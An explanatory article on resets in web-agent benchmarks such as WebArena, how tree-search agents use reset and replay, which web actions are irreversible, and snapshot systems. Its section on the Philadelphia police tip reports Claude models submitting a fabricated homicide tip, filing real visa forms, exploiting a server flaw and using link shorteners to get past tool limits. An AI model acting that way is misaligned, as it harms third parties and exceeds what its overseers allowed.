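# Environment resets, irreversible actions and fair comparison of web agents

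## What is a reset, and why do web-agent benchmarks have one?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by clicking, typing and navigating. A user gives it an instruction, such as "buy the cheapest desk lamp that arrives by Friday", and the agent carries it out in a browser, usually with a large language model choosing each action. Researchers compare web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a check that decides whether the agent completed it. Many benchmarks run on copies of websites that the researchers host themselves, because this lets them reset the site. A reset returns the whole site to its starting state, which no visitor to a live site can do.

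Benchmark designers added resets so that every agent would be tested on the same websites. Some agents now also use them mid-task to undo a mistake and try something else. This helps considerably, but agents on the live web mostly cannot do it, which is why it has become contentious to compare agents that reset with agents that do not.

### How a web agent works

The agent works in a loop. It receives an observation of the current page and chooses an action, the browser executes the action, the website responds, and the agent receives a new observation. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of the same name that many later papers use. In this benchmark, an observation consists of the page's address, the list of open tabs and the content of the current tab, shown as a screenshot, raw HTML or an accessibility tree (a compact outline of the page's buttons, links and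 text). The agent can click, type, scroll, switch tabs, go back and open an address, as an ordinary user would.

The harness is the software around this loop. It supplies the observations, executes the actions, enforces limits such as a maximum number of steps, and grades the result. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes BrowserGym, a widely shared harness in which each task has two functions. One brings the browser to the starting point and returns the goal. The other runs after every action and checks whether the agent has finished.

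Zhou and colleagues write the environment as ⟨S, A, O, T⟩. S is the set of possible states, where a state is everything about the sites and the browser at one moment. A is the set of actions and O the set of observations. T is the transition function, which gives the state that follows when the agent takes an action:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

The agent never sees the state sₜ directly. It sees an observation oₜ and picks its action aₜ based on the instruction, oₜ, and its earlier actions and observations. The observation can omit much of the state. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the state may include entries in the site's database that the agent cannot read.

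WebArena defines its transition function T as deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) allows for chance in T because page content can change by itself. This difference determines whether an agent can return to an earlier state by repeating its steps.

### Page state and stored state

Dihan and colleagues also divide the state into page state and stored state, a distinction that matters for resets. Page state exists only in the open browser page and includes the scroll position, open menus and text that the agent has typed but not submitted. Stored state persists after the page closes and includes the site's database, as well as cookies and other data that the browser keeps between visits.

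A shopping cart shows the difference. Suppose the agent opens a lamp's product page, scrolls down, types "2" into the quantity box and clicks "Add to Cart". Until the click, the scroll position and the "2" are page state, and closing the tab would lose both. After the click, the shop has a record of two lamps in the customer's cart. WebArena's shop runs on Magento, Adobe's e-commerce software, and according to Adobe's *Persistent cart workflow*, a logged-in customer sees the same cart on any browser or device. Pressing the back button returns the agent to an earlier page but doesn't restore the shop's earlier state, so the lamps stay in the cart.

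The agent can remove the lamps again, so a change to stored state need not be permanent. An action is irreversible if the agent cannot undo its effect with the means it has. The usual example is placing an order in a shop that offers no cancellation.

### How WebArena resets its sites

WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted sites, including a shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum, a copy of the software-development platform GitLab and an administration site for an online store. Zhou and colleagues avoided live websites because these block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs and change their content and configuration without notice. Two agents tested a month apart on live sites would therefore face different tasks.

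Each site comes as a Docker image, a package of the site's code, its database and the other software it needs. Starting the image creates a container, which is a running copy. The agent's actions change only the container. To reset a site, the operator stops and deletes the container and starts a new one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute depending on the site.

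WebArena's graders depend on resets. For tasks that change something, they inspect the resulting state. For example, when the task is to post the question "whether I need a car in NYC", the grader looks up the latest post and checks its forum and text. If a previous agent's post were still on the site, an agent that did nothing could pass. Leftover changes can also cause a right answer to be marked wrong. Another WebArena task is to find out when the customer last bought shampoo, and if an earlier agent had bought some, the answer key would be out of date.

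The shampoo task only reads the site, and Zhou and colleagues note that many tasks are like this and need no reset afterwards. In practice, resets are even less frequent. WebArena's setup instructions, as reproduced by the software directory ecosyste.ms, call for a reset once all 812 tasks are done, and BrowserGym likewise restores the containers before the next agent starts. Within one agent's run, BrowserGym follows a prescribed task order to keep one task's changes to the site from interfering with another task. As a result, only two to four WebArena tasks can run at a time.

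Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, tested how state left over from one run can change the score of another, using fixed sequences of actions and no language model. Run A asked a service to change a value, sometimes after a short delay, and run B passed if the service still held B's own starting value. When the two runs shared the service, A changed B's score in 150 of 200 pairs, which was every pair with a delay. When the evaluator waited for A's change to finish, then restored the value and checked it, B's score never changed. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays themselves, so the result doesn't measure how often this happens in real benchmarks. It shows that a reset can come too early, while an operation from the last run is still pending. They also reviewed the public documents of ten benchmarks and found WebArena's reset procedure explicit, but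 found no account of whether anything outside the sites is also reset.

Newer benchmarks still depend on resets, and some reset more often. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Apple's desktop system, destroys the container after every task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) hosts its own web applications with a saved initial state for each task. Resetting is harder when the benchmark's designers do not control the server. *SCUBA* (2025) uses test accounts on Salesforce, a commercial platform for managing customer data, where a complete reset would require creating a new account each time. *SCUBA* instead downloads the account's configuration files at the start and afterwards reverts the ones the agent changed.

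### Resets between tasks and resets during a task

Formally, a reset is an operation R that returns every state to the starting state, so R(s) = s₀ for all s in S. How a reset affects a comparison depends entirely on when it happens.

If the harness applies R after one agent has finished and before the next begins, the reset makes the measurement repeatable and no agent gains anything. But if R happens while an agent is still working on the task, the agent can take an action, see the result, and then undo the action while keeping what it learned. Koh and colleagues' best-first search, for instance, resets the sites to return to an earlier branch.

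R is not among the actions in A. No click or keystroke in WebArena's action list restores a database. In the tools for WebArena-Verified, a later version of the benchmark, ServiceNow's *Environment Control* places a small control server inside each site's container, and the test runner sends its reset request there, separately from the browser traffic. An agent that resets during a task is therefore using a harness function that a customer of the shop would not have.

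Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, have for some time distinguished between resets during training and resets during evaluation. In *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) let their agent return to earlier states only during training, and note that tree-search algorithms usually assume the agent can also do this during evaluation. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise focuses on policies (rules for choosing actions) that work without resets after training. A web agent that resets during a benchmark task is using resets during evaluation, when both papers do without them.

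### Four levels of access

Agents differ in how far back they can go and in what the return costs them.

| Access | Where the agent can return to | Cost of getting back to step k |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-only | Nowhere; it can repair a mistake only by further actions | Whatever the repair takes, if a repair exists |
| Restart | The starting state | One reset, then k steps that the agent must choose again |
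| Replay | Any earlier state that the same actions reproduce | One reset, then k recorded actions |
| Snapshot | Any state that the harness has saved | One restore |

Theorists have close equivalents for these. Yin and colleagues define *online access*, in which the agent can move forward or go back to an initial state, and *local access*, in which it can return to any state it has already observed. Online access corresponds to restart, and local access to replay or snapshot. Forward-only access resembles the setting of *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023), where each episode begins in whatever state the last one ended. The standard protocol in reinforcement learning lets the agent restart, so it already allows more than a customer can do in a live shop. The level of access can also affect whether a problem is tractable. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari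 (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, treat access as part of the definition of the problem. They prove that one kind of learning problem stays intractable even with local access, and contrast this with an earlier result in which local access makes another kind tractable.

The desk-lamp task takes place in an invented shop with three lamps. Lamp A costs $18, B costs $21 and C costs $25. The shop shows the delivery date only on the confirmation page, after the customer has ordered, and it accepts no cancellations. A would arrive next Monday, B on Thursday and C on Wednesday. The correct purchase is B.

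With forward-only access, the agent has one run. If it orders A, it learns about Monday too late. It can then order B as well, but the customer would own two lamps. A grader that checked only the latest order would pass this run, while a stricter one would fail it. A careful agent would search the help pages for delivery times before ordering, or ask the user. If neither helped, it would have to guess or stop.

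Being able to restart changes the task. The agent orders A, reads "Monday" and starts again in a shop with no orders. The reset has erased the order but not the agent's notes, if its designers let it keep any, so this time it orders B, reads "Thursday" and is done. It has used a purchase to look something up. It still has to go through the shop a second time, though, and because language models do not always choose the same action twice, it may make a mistake at a step it got right before.

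Replay removes that risk. Say the agent took ten actions to enter the delivery address and reach the list of lamps. The harness resets the shop and repeats those ten actions from its record, without consulting the model, and the agent continues from the list. In the notation above, the state after k actions is

sₖ = T(… T(T(s₀, a₀), a₁) …, aₖ₋₁)

so if T is deterministic, the same start and the same actions must lead to the same sₖ. Replay thus needs no privilege beyond restart access, only an environment that behaves the same way each time. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, warn that it may not: slow loading, animations and other matters of timing can make a replay drift away from the original path. In the shop, a late-loading advertisement could push the list down, and a click at recorded coordinates would land on the wrong lamp.

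With snapshot access, the harness saves the full state at the list of lamps, including the typed address, and restores it on demand. It can also duplicate the saved state, which *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agents' state, calls a *fork*. The agent could then order A, B and C in three copies of the shop at once, compare the confirmation pages and keep the copy with B. Restoring a snapshot is also faster than replaying steps. Chai and colleagues, who use snapshots to train agents, measured about 3 seconds to restore a saved state in each of two test environments, against 15.7 seconds to replay ten steps in one and 11.3 in the other. The saving grows with the length of the path, because a replay has to repeat every step.

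## How does tree search use resets?

An agent that picks one action at a time and never goes back must continue from wherever its mistakes leave it. Tree search lets it try several actions from the same state, compare the results and continue from the most promising one. The possible action sequences form a tree, with the starting state as its root, actions as branches and the resulting states as nodes. The agent needs a reset when it backtracks, which means leaving one branch and returning to an earlier state to try another.

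Koh and colleagues present their method as the first tree search to raise the success rate of language-model agents on realistic websites. It is a best-first search, so it always continues from the most promising state found so far, anywhere in the tree.

### Best-first search step by step

The search needs a way to propose actions and a way to judge the results. In the main experiments, GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, did both, with a different prompt for each.

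The model reads the current page and writes 20 answers, each a short piece of reasoning that ends in a proposed action. The answers differ because the model samples its words with some randomness. The search keeps the five most frequent actions, so the branching factor b is 5.

The value function scores how likely a state is to be a successful end to the task:

vₚ = f(I, {o₁, …, oₚ}), a number between 0 and 1

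Here, I is the user's instruction and o₁ to oₚ are the observations on the way to the state. GPT-4o takes recent screenshots, the actions so far and the page's address as input, and outputs 1 if the task has succeeded, 0.5 if it has not succeeded but is on the right track, and 0 if it has failed. The search averages 20 of these outputs. For example, four 1s, ten 0.5s and six 0s would give a score of 0.45.

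States that the agent has yet to visit wait in a priority queue called the frontier. A search from the agent's current state runs as follows:

1. Take the state with the highest priority from the frontier and go to it.
2. Score it with the value function. If the score is the highest so far, record this state as the best one.
3. Stop if the score reaches a threshold θ, or if the search has now scored 20 states, which is its budget c.
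4. Otherwise, unless the branch has reached the depth limit d of 5, propose five actions and add the states they lead to to the frontier. Their priority is the score of the state just visited.
5. Return to step 1.

When the search stops, the agent goes to the best state and commits to the path there, which may be several actions long. It then starts a new search from that state. The run ends after at most five committed actions. Five branches at each of five levels would make 3,905 states below the root, so a budget of 20 covers about half a percent of the tree. The result therefore depends heavily on which states come first in the queue.

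A new state enters the queue with its parent's score because the agent has not evaluated it yet. Koh and colleagues chose this to save time, because scoring all five new states at once would require the agent to return to the parent after each one. Their pseudocode lists the five actions as executed in step 4, but the agent saves this time only if it waits to execute each action until the resulting state reaches the front of the queue.

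### Going back by reset and replay

The browser's back button is not good enough for search. It doesn't undo changes to the cart, and it can lose the scroll position and any text the agent had typed, such as an address in a form.

For each state in the frontier, Koh and colleagues store the full list of actions that leads to it from the task's starting page. To return to a state, the search resets the environment and replays those actions.

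In this example, which uses invented scores, the agent is on the home page of the desk-lamp shop. That page has a score of 0.40. The agent resets only when the next state does not continue its current path.

| Visit | State | Depth | Priority | Score | Resets | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Lighting" category | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Lamp A's page | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
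| 3 | Lamp B's page | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Search results for "lamp" | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Lamp B in the cart | 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | | | | 3 | 8 |

The agent opens the category and then lamp A, one click each. Lamp A looks wrong, and the next state in the queue is its sibling, lamp B. To reach it, the agent resets, opens the category again and clicks on B. The search results are one step from the home page, so reaching them takes a reset and one action. To reach the last state, the agent resets again, repeats the two clicks that lead to lamp B and adds the lamp to the cart.

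Visiting five states thus took three resets and eight actions, three of which were repeats. An agent with snapshots would need three restores and only the five new actions. The appendix to Koh and colleagues' paper describes a reset before each new node, even one that continues the current path. On that reading, the same five visits would take four resets and nine actions. Later searches take more actions because replay always begins at the task's starting page, so an agent that has already committed to two actions must repeat both on every return. The agent may also have to reset once more at the end to return to the best state, as it would have here if that state had been the search results.

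### Does the reset restore the site or only the browser?

Koh and colleagues write that they "reset the environment", but the evidence suggests they only open a fresh browser session and leave the agent's changes in the site's database. On WebArena, resetting the environment would normally mean restoring the sites and their databases.

Their appendix describes the initial state as "often the website homepage", and the two advantages it gives for resetting over using the back button concern page state, namely scroll position and typed text. In the setup instructions for their code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *search-agents*, the user hosts the sites separately and saves login cookies for the browser to load. The code builds on WebArena's, and in WebArena's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms also reproduces, restoring the sites is a separate job for after all 812 tasks. BrowserGym's package for VisualWebArena,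 a sister benchmark whose tasks involve images, likewise has a dedicated function for triggering a full reset of the sites remotely.

The most direct evidence comes from Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024), who ran and then modified this browser code. They report in *EXACT* that after backtracking, a page may differ from the first visit, and give the example of search history, which is stored in the website's database and "cannot be reset". The code may, however, be able to restore the data of VisualWebArena's classifieds site, because the setup instructions include a reset token for that site, though for none of the others.

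The difference can be put in symbols. Write a state as s = (x, y), where x is everything in the browser and y is the site's database. A full reset and a browser reset are then

R(x, y) = (x₀, y₀) and R′(x, y) = (x₀, y)

Replay needs the same start every time. R always provides it, but R′ does so only if no branch so far has changed y.

A full reset removes all effects of an abandoned branch, such as an order for lamp A, so the grader evaluates only the effects of the path the agent committed to.

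A browser reset does not cancel the order for lamp A, so the customer has two lamps once the agent orders lamp B. Replay can also repeat a change. Suppose the search puts lamp B in the cart, tries other branches, finds nothing better and returns to its best state. The replay clicks "Add to Cart" again, and the cart holds two of lamp B. A grader that checks the quantity would fail this run even though the search had found the right answer. A grader may also wrongly pass an agent if a branch the agent rejected had posted the comment that the task asked for.

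The two kinds of reset hardly differ for tasks that only read the site, but when a task changes something, a browser reset doesn't undo the change. It only does what a customer on a live site could do by opening a new browser window, logging in and repeating the clicks.

Stored state that survives a reset can also disrupt the replay. The agent refers to buttons and links by number, and if the page has changed, the numbers shift and a recorded click may hit the wrong element. Yu and colleagues ran best-first search with the original browser code on 20 classifieds tasks and found such mismatches in 40% of them. Matching elements by their descriptions instead of their numbers helped to reduce this to 10%. The success rate was 45% both with the original code and with all the changes, so the mismatches had no visible effect on success in this small sample.

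### What search added

The published results are from 2024 and are low by the standard of later agents, but they are still useful because they compare the same agent with and without search. Search raised the GPT-4o agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena's 910 tasks and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena's 812 tasks. Allowing the agent 30 actions instead of five without search raised its VisualWebArena success rate only to 19.8%. Search helped most on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, where it raised the success rate from 12.7% to 22.2%. Koh and colleagues suspect that their depth limit suited these tasks best.

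A weaker agent, built on Meta's open model Llama-3-70B, gained more with search. Its success rate on VisualWebArena rose from 7.6% to 16.7%, but GPT-4o scored its states, so some of that gain came from a stronger model's evaluations. When LLaVA, an open model, scored the states instead, the agent reached 13.5%.

The team then varied the parts of the method on 200 VisualWebArena tasks.

| Method on the 200 tasks | Success rate |
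|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| Re-ranking of complete runs | about 30% |
| Search one action deep, budget 20 | 32.0% |
| Search five deep, budget 5 | 32.0% |
| Search five deep, budget 20 | 37.0% |
| The same, with the true reward as value function | 43.5% |

Re-ranking is the most relevant comparison for resets. The agent makes several complete attempts, each from the start, and the value function picks the best. This requires only restart access, since the agent never returns to a midpoint. With five attempts, re-ranking uses roughly as much computation as search with a budget of 5, and search came out ahead by at least two percentage points, or four tasks out of 200. This small margin is weak evidence that returning to midpoints helps. The evidence is stronger at the larger budget, because search kept improving with more computation, while re-ranking levelled off at about seven attempts.

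Looking just one action ahead accounted for 7.5 of the 12.5 points that the full search added. At that depth, the agent has to repeat little of the path to go back.

In the last row, the benchmark's own grader scored the states during the search. No real agent could do this, since the grader has access to the answer. The agent could reach an acceptable end state in at least 43.5% of the tasks but succeeded in 37.0% when it relied on GPT-4o's scores, which gives an idea of how much the search loses to inaccurate scores. With a single GPT-4o verdict per state instead of an average of 20, the success rate fell to 28.5%.

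### Speed and irreversible actions

Koh and colleagues list slow speed as a limitation. A search with a budget of 20 can need up to 20 times as many language model calls as an agent without search, and resetting and replaying add to the delay. In Yu and colleagues' trial on 20 tasks, the original code took an average of 33 minutes per task. Processing pages in parallel and storing the results for pages already seen cut this to 10 minutes, which means that much of the original time was spent re-reading pages after each return.

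Their other main limitation is irreversible actions, which they call destructive. They say a deployed agent would have to exclude these from its search. Dihan and colleagues add that one such action can make it impossible to restore even the starting state, which replay needs.

Koh and colleagues suggest preventing destructive actions with a classifier that recognises them in advance, hand-written rules for pages that are off limits, or a world model in which the agent could simulate an action instead of taking it. They also propose building the safeguard into the value function, and describe the ease of doing so as an advantage of tree search. This would not work with their current algorithm, because the value function scores a state only after the agent has reached it, when an order, for example, has already been placed. A safeguard has to evaluate a proposed action before the agent carries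 it out.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Best-first search does not allow for errors in the value function's scores. If the function underrates a state, the search puts off everything below that state and may never reach it. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which the Go program AlphaGo used, guards against this by keeping statistics and returning to branches that it has tried only a few times.

For each action a in state s, it records N(s, a), the number of times it has tried the action, and Q(s, a), the average score that followed. Each iteration has four stages:

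- **Selection:** starting from the current state, walk down the tree, choosing an action at each node, until reaching a leaf.
- **Expansion:** add new actions at the leaf.
- **Simulation:** estimate how well things would go from there.
- **Backpropagation:** update N and Q for every action on the path.

The standard rule for selection picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

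where N(s) is the number of visits to the state and c sets how much the search favours rarely tried actions. Take a state with ten visits and c = 1. Clicking on a category has an average score of 0.6 after seven tries, and using the search box has 0.4 after three. The formula gives 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 for the category and 0.4 + 0.88 = 1.28 for the search box, so the search box gets the next try despite its lower average.

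The classic simulation stage plays random moves to the end of the game. Random clicking on a website would rarely complete a task and could well make an unwanted purchase, so the web versions described below use a language model's judgement instead.

MCTS needs to return to the same state at the start of every iteration. In a board game this is easy, because the program holds the position in memory and can copy it. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (2023) introduced LATS, which applies MCTS to language agents, based on the observation that many language-model tasks "allow reverting to earlier steps". One of its tests was HotPotQA, a set of questions to answer from text, where going back can be as simple as deleting the latest lines from the model's input. A website can't be returned to an earlier state this way. According to the documentation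 of AG2, a framework for building agents, LATS also samples several actions from a state and executes them in parallel. In an online shop, that would require a separate copy of the site for each action.

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes MCTS as often unsuitable for Docker containers, because a program cannot easily save and restore their intermediate states. WebArena's sites run in such containers. The paper instead uses methods that do not return to an intermediate state, such as choosing among complete attempts.

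Yu and colleagues nevertheless ran MCTS on these sites, using their modified browser code. In their pseudocode, each iteration starts at the agent's current state and executes the chosen actions down to a leaf. With reset and replay, an iteration that ends ℓ levels down therefore requires one reset and t + ℓ actions, where t is the number of actions already committed. Best-first search can avoid some of these resets and replayed actions by continuing along its current path.

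Their selection rule also takes account of P(a | s), the probability that the language model proposes the action. The second term of the formula becomes

U(s, a) = c · P(a | s) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

so a rarely tried action gets a large bonus only if the model also considers it plausible. When the time for searching runs out, the agent commits to the most-visited action, a single step, and builds a new tree from the next state.

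The full method, R-MCTS, adds a value function based on debate and a reflection step. In the debate, the model generates arguments that a state is promising and then that it is not, and a further call decides between them. After each task, the reflection step finds the actions whose results differed most from what the model predicted, has the model write a lesson about each, and stores the lessons. On later tasks, the method retrieves the two most relevant lessons, which remain stored even when the site is reset.

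On VisualWebArena, R-MCTS succeeded on 33.7% of tasks, against 21.9% without search, and used about nine times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It is less clear how much of this gain is due to MCTS itself. Yu and colleagues write that MCTS consistently beat the other search methods, but in their results plain MCTS did slightly worse than best-first search on the shop (29.4% against 30.3%). It did better on the classifieds site (37.6% against 33.8%) and the forum (23.8% against 21.9%), and used more tokens on all three. They also reworded 127 task instructions to make clear what the grader required, so these figures are not comparable with those of Koh and colleagues.

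The same team tried to train the model itself to backtrack. They turned search trees from the classifieds site into single long records, including wrong turns, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 35 of them. Afterwards, without a search algorithm, the model would go back when the site's search box gave poor results and use the category filters instead. It completed 27.8% of the classifieds tasks, compared with 22.2% before training and 32.1% for R-MCTS. The 27.8% is inflated because it includes tasks from the training set, on which the model scored 80%. On unseen tasks it scored 18.6%.

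A more recent method reduces the number of actions that a search has to take. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLAN-MCTS*, search over short plans such as "Filter results by price" rather than over single clicks. One model proposes up to three plans at each node, and another carries out the selected plan click by click. The reward is a product:

R = r_micro × r_macro

The first factor is 1 if the agent completed the plan and 0 if not. The second, between 0 and 1, estimates progress on the whole task. A plan that sounds right but fails in practice therefore scores 0, unless another model can repair it.

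Zhang and colleagues say they dropped random simulation because web environments are irreversible. Their method still executes every plan it tests on the actual site, and its selection stage starts from the root, so it needs a way to return there as much as the other methods do. Taking fewer random actions reduces accidents, but executing a plan such as "place the order" would have the same effect on the shop even if the search later discarded that branch.

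All of the paper's own variants ran in one environment, which makes the comparison unusually clean. With GPT-5-mini on WebArena, MCTS over single actions scored 45.8%, barely more than the 45.5% of a simpler search. MCTS over plans scored 55.3%, against 50.0% for the simpler search over plans. MCTS helped noticeably only when each branch represented a meaningful step. MCTS also executed 28% fewer actions on the sites when it searched over plans instead of single actions.

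## What can be rewound outside a benchmark, and what cannot?

WebArena's shop has no warehouse, card payments or other active customers, so deleting its container removes every effect of an order. A real shop charges a card, sends an email and packs the item, and an agent cannot undo all of that. But much of what an agent does on a live site is easy to undo, and rewinding the computer the agent runs on now takes few resources.

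### What undoing an action takes

Web actions differ in what it takes to undo them.

| What undoing takes | In an online shop | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Scrolling down a list of lamps | Opening a menu |
| Another action by the agent | Putting a lamp in the cart | Changing a profile setting |
| Someone else's consent, or a fee | Buying a lamp that the shop may take back | Booking a hotel room with a cancellation charge |
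| No known means | Placing an order that the shop will not cancel | Sending a message that the recipient has read |

Undoing an action rarely restores the exact earlier state. If an agent cancels an order, the customer's history still lists the cancelled order and the inbox holds two emails about it. In practice, an action a that leads from state s to s′ = T(s, a) counts as undone if further actions lead from s′ to a state the user would accept in place of s, but replay needs a closer match to s.

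An agent working alone can undo an action in the third row only if the user has authorised it to pay the fee or ask for the refund. Without that authority, the action is as irreversible for the agent as one in the last row, although the user could still undo it later.

The same action can belong in different rows on different sites. The invented lamp shop accepts no cancellations, so clicking "Place order" there belongs in the last row. The same click belongs in the second row if the shop puts a "Cancel" link beside each new order.

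Some actions can also be undone only for a limited time. Some email services hold outgoing mail for a few seconds so the sender can recall it, and many hotels allow free cancellation until a certain date. This time runs out while a search explores other branches. The searches that Yu and colleagues timed took many minutes per task, much longer than the few seconds available to recall an email.

What can be undone also depends on permissions. A customer may be unable to cancel an order that the shop's administrator could easily cancel. A forum member can often delete a post, but not the replies to it or the notification emails that the forum has already sent.

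The wording on a button does not show whether clicking it can be undone. "Submit" changes almost nothing on a search form, but on a police tip form it sends a statement to investigators. Software that tries to recognise destructive actions in advance therefore has to infer their consequences from the page.

### Why replay fails on live sites

Replay can fail even if every action so far is easy to undo, because on a live site the next state also depends on things the agent does not control:

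sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

Here, wₜ stands for everything else that affects the site at that moment, such as other customers, the shop's staff and the clock. A benchmark keeps w nearly constant by hosting the site privately. On a live site, the agent can repeat its own actions (a₀, a₁, …) but not these outside conditions (w₀, w₁, …). *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) lists timing, background activity and responses from remote servers as reasons that repeating an agent's actions may give a different outcome.

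The most obvious changes are to content. Shops reorder their search results, rotate advertisements and show different layouts to different visitors. Even in Yu and colleagues' trial, on a self-hosted site that only the agent was changing, recorded clicks sometimes hit the wrong element.

Logins can also make a replay fail. The session may expire before the replay starts, and a code sent to the user's phone usually works only once. Opening a fresh browser may prompt the site to ask for another code or show a CAPTCHA, and the recorded path includes neither step.

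Replay also increases traffic to the site. If the list of lamps is ten actions from the start, a search that returns to it 20 times repeats 200 actions. Many sites limit how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, so they may block a search that goes back too often.

Stock levels and other users can change the answer to the task. Suppose only one lamp B is in stock when the agent first opens its page. While the agent looks at lamp C, another customer buys the last lamp B, and the replay reaches a page that reads "Sold out". The agent may also cause this itself. Some shops and most ticket sites reserve an item once it is in a cart, so a lamp left in the cart of an abandoned session could be unavailable in the next one.

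Replaying a path becomes less reliable as the path gets longer. If each repeated step has a 98% chance of giving the same result, independently of the others, a ten-step replay works with probability 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. If a search makes five such replays, all of them succeed with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An irreversible action can look ordinary, as an incident at Anthropic shows. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching pages.

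According to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases, and filled in the form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

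Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of Claude's instructions, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Claude therefore had to judge whether submitting a tip was destructive.

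After Claude sent the tip, Anthropic could not have removed it from the police site's records by resetting the test environment, whether it restarted the browser or restored the whole machine. The police learned of the tip 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They found it marked as spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The spam marking limited the damage. If a detective had followed up the tip, the police could have deleted the record but not recovered the hours spent on it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

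The Associated Press also describes a second incident, in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic does not name the site. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes what is probably the same incident, in which agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August after their practice environments had failed to load. If that account is right, the agents submitted the forms on the live site instead of the copy they were supposed to use, where a reset would have erased them.

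Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and that it has notified every government agency involved. It attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task, and is changing Claude's training to reduce this. It has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Such monitoring can shorten a delay like the one in Philadelphia, but it has to stop the agent before the form is submitted to prevent a false tip.

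### What a snapshot can restore

Rewinding is far easier when everything the agent changes is on a machine that the agent's operator controls. Programmers have long kept earlier versions of their code, many document editors do the same for text, and a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) can return to a saved state with its programs still open. The main obstacle has been the computing resources required, particularly in training, where an agent attempts the same tasks many times in parallel. Huang and colleagues give the example of 256 simultaneous attempts, which need a terabyte of memory at 4 GB each.

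BunshinRL, the training system that Huang and colleagues built, reduces this cost by duplicating a running container instead of starting a new one. It briefly freezes the container, records its processes, open files and connections, and then recreates the processes in a second container. The two containers share memory at first. When either one changes a piece of memory, the system gives it a separate copy of that piece, a technique called copy-on-write. Files work in much the same way. The original container resumes without waiting for anything to be written to disk.

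Huang and colleagues put the browser, the WebArena shop and the shop's database in the same container. Copying the container therefore captures the page and the stored data at the same moment, including a half-typed address and the contents of the cart. Restoring the copy also rewinds the database, which the browser reset in Koh and colleagues' search does not appear to do.

BunshinRL arranges its saved states as a tree, with the starting state as the root and an action on each branch. If a new attempt begins with the same actions as an earlier one, the system skips them and continues from the saved state. It does not save every state, so to reach an unsaved one, it restores the nearest earlier saved state and replays the few actions in between. To save time, it also carries out a predicted action in a copy of the environment while the model is still generating its next action, and discards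 the copy if the prediction was wrong.

On WebArena's shopping tasks, BunshinRL's peak memory use was 43% lower than that of AgentENV, a system that duplicates small virtual machines. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, BunshinRL's peak was 30% lower than with CRIU, a standard tool that writes each saved state to disk. Reusing saved states and predicting actions shortened one pass through the OSWorld training tasks by 18%, from 20.8 to 17.0 minutes, and added about 1 GB to a peak memory use of 69 GB. The paper's headline figure for time saved is 23%. The agents earned the same average reward with and without these shortcuts.

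Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Sandbox*, go further and let many environments share one running copy of the application. Each environment keeps only its own changes, in what they call a state capsule. An environment's view of a database, for instance, is

V = b ⊕ δ

where b is the original data, which all environments share and none can change, and δ is this environment's private changes. In the lamp shop, b would contain the catalogue and δ the order for lamp A. To reset the environment, the system starts again from b with an empty δ. To duplicate it, the system creates a second environment that starts with the same δ and records its own changes from then on.

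Before a reset, CUA-Sandbox stops new requests and waits for pending ones and background work to finish. This guards against the premature resets that Casheekar and Tangirala warned about. The isolation still depends on the designers identifying everything an agent can change. If they overlook a shared cache, for example, one agent's actions could affect another's pages.

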